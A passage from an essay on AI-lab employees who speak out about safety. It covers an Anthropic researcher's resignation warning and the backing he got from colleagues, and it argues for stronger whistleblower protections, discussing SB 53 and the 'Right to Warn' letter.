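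Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic probably did little to slow the company, but it did much more to support binding rules. He lost whatever influence a new employee had inside Anthropic and gained some with legislators. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, while the council was considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

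Other researchers can't count on the same result. Several had left AI companies with similar warnings before him, but few attracted this much attention. Resignations would presumably attract less attention as they became more common.

Coxon was also harder to dismiss because two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

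Coxon and Hubinger may both have chosen well. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so staying would have added to the race. Hubinger works on making them safe, and his warning carried more weight because he was still responsible for that work. He gave something up by being candid with his employer's customers and investors, though much less than Coxon did. The choice is hardest for a pretraining researcher who shares their fears and has real influence over how the company trains its models. To justify staying, she would need to use that influence.

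### Protection for staff who speak out

Whether an employee owes testimony or a public warning depends partly on how much she would lose by it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. Few people could be expected to take that risk, and the duty to support rules does not require someone with modest savings to make so large a sacrifice.

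In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. An employee who supports a new rule may therefore have no legal protection when she tells legislators that something dangerous is still allowed.

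California's SB 53 closed part of this gap in 2025 by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no law has been broken. But late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The law also protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not posts on X.

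Even a protected employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, and neither can a colleague deciding whether to raise a similar concern.

Developers can reduce these risks without waiting for Congress. A company could promise not to enforce its confidentiality agreements against staff who tell legislators about safety problems, while still protecting its trade secrets. This would hardly weaken its competitive position, so a company that says it wants binding rules has little excuse for refusing. Such a promise would also help legislators check what the company tells them. Anthropic, for example, gave Congress an explanation of its models' attacks that it later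 withdrew. Any employee who doubted that explanation at the time would have needed to know she could safely say so.
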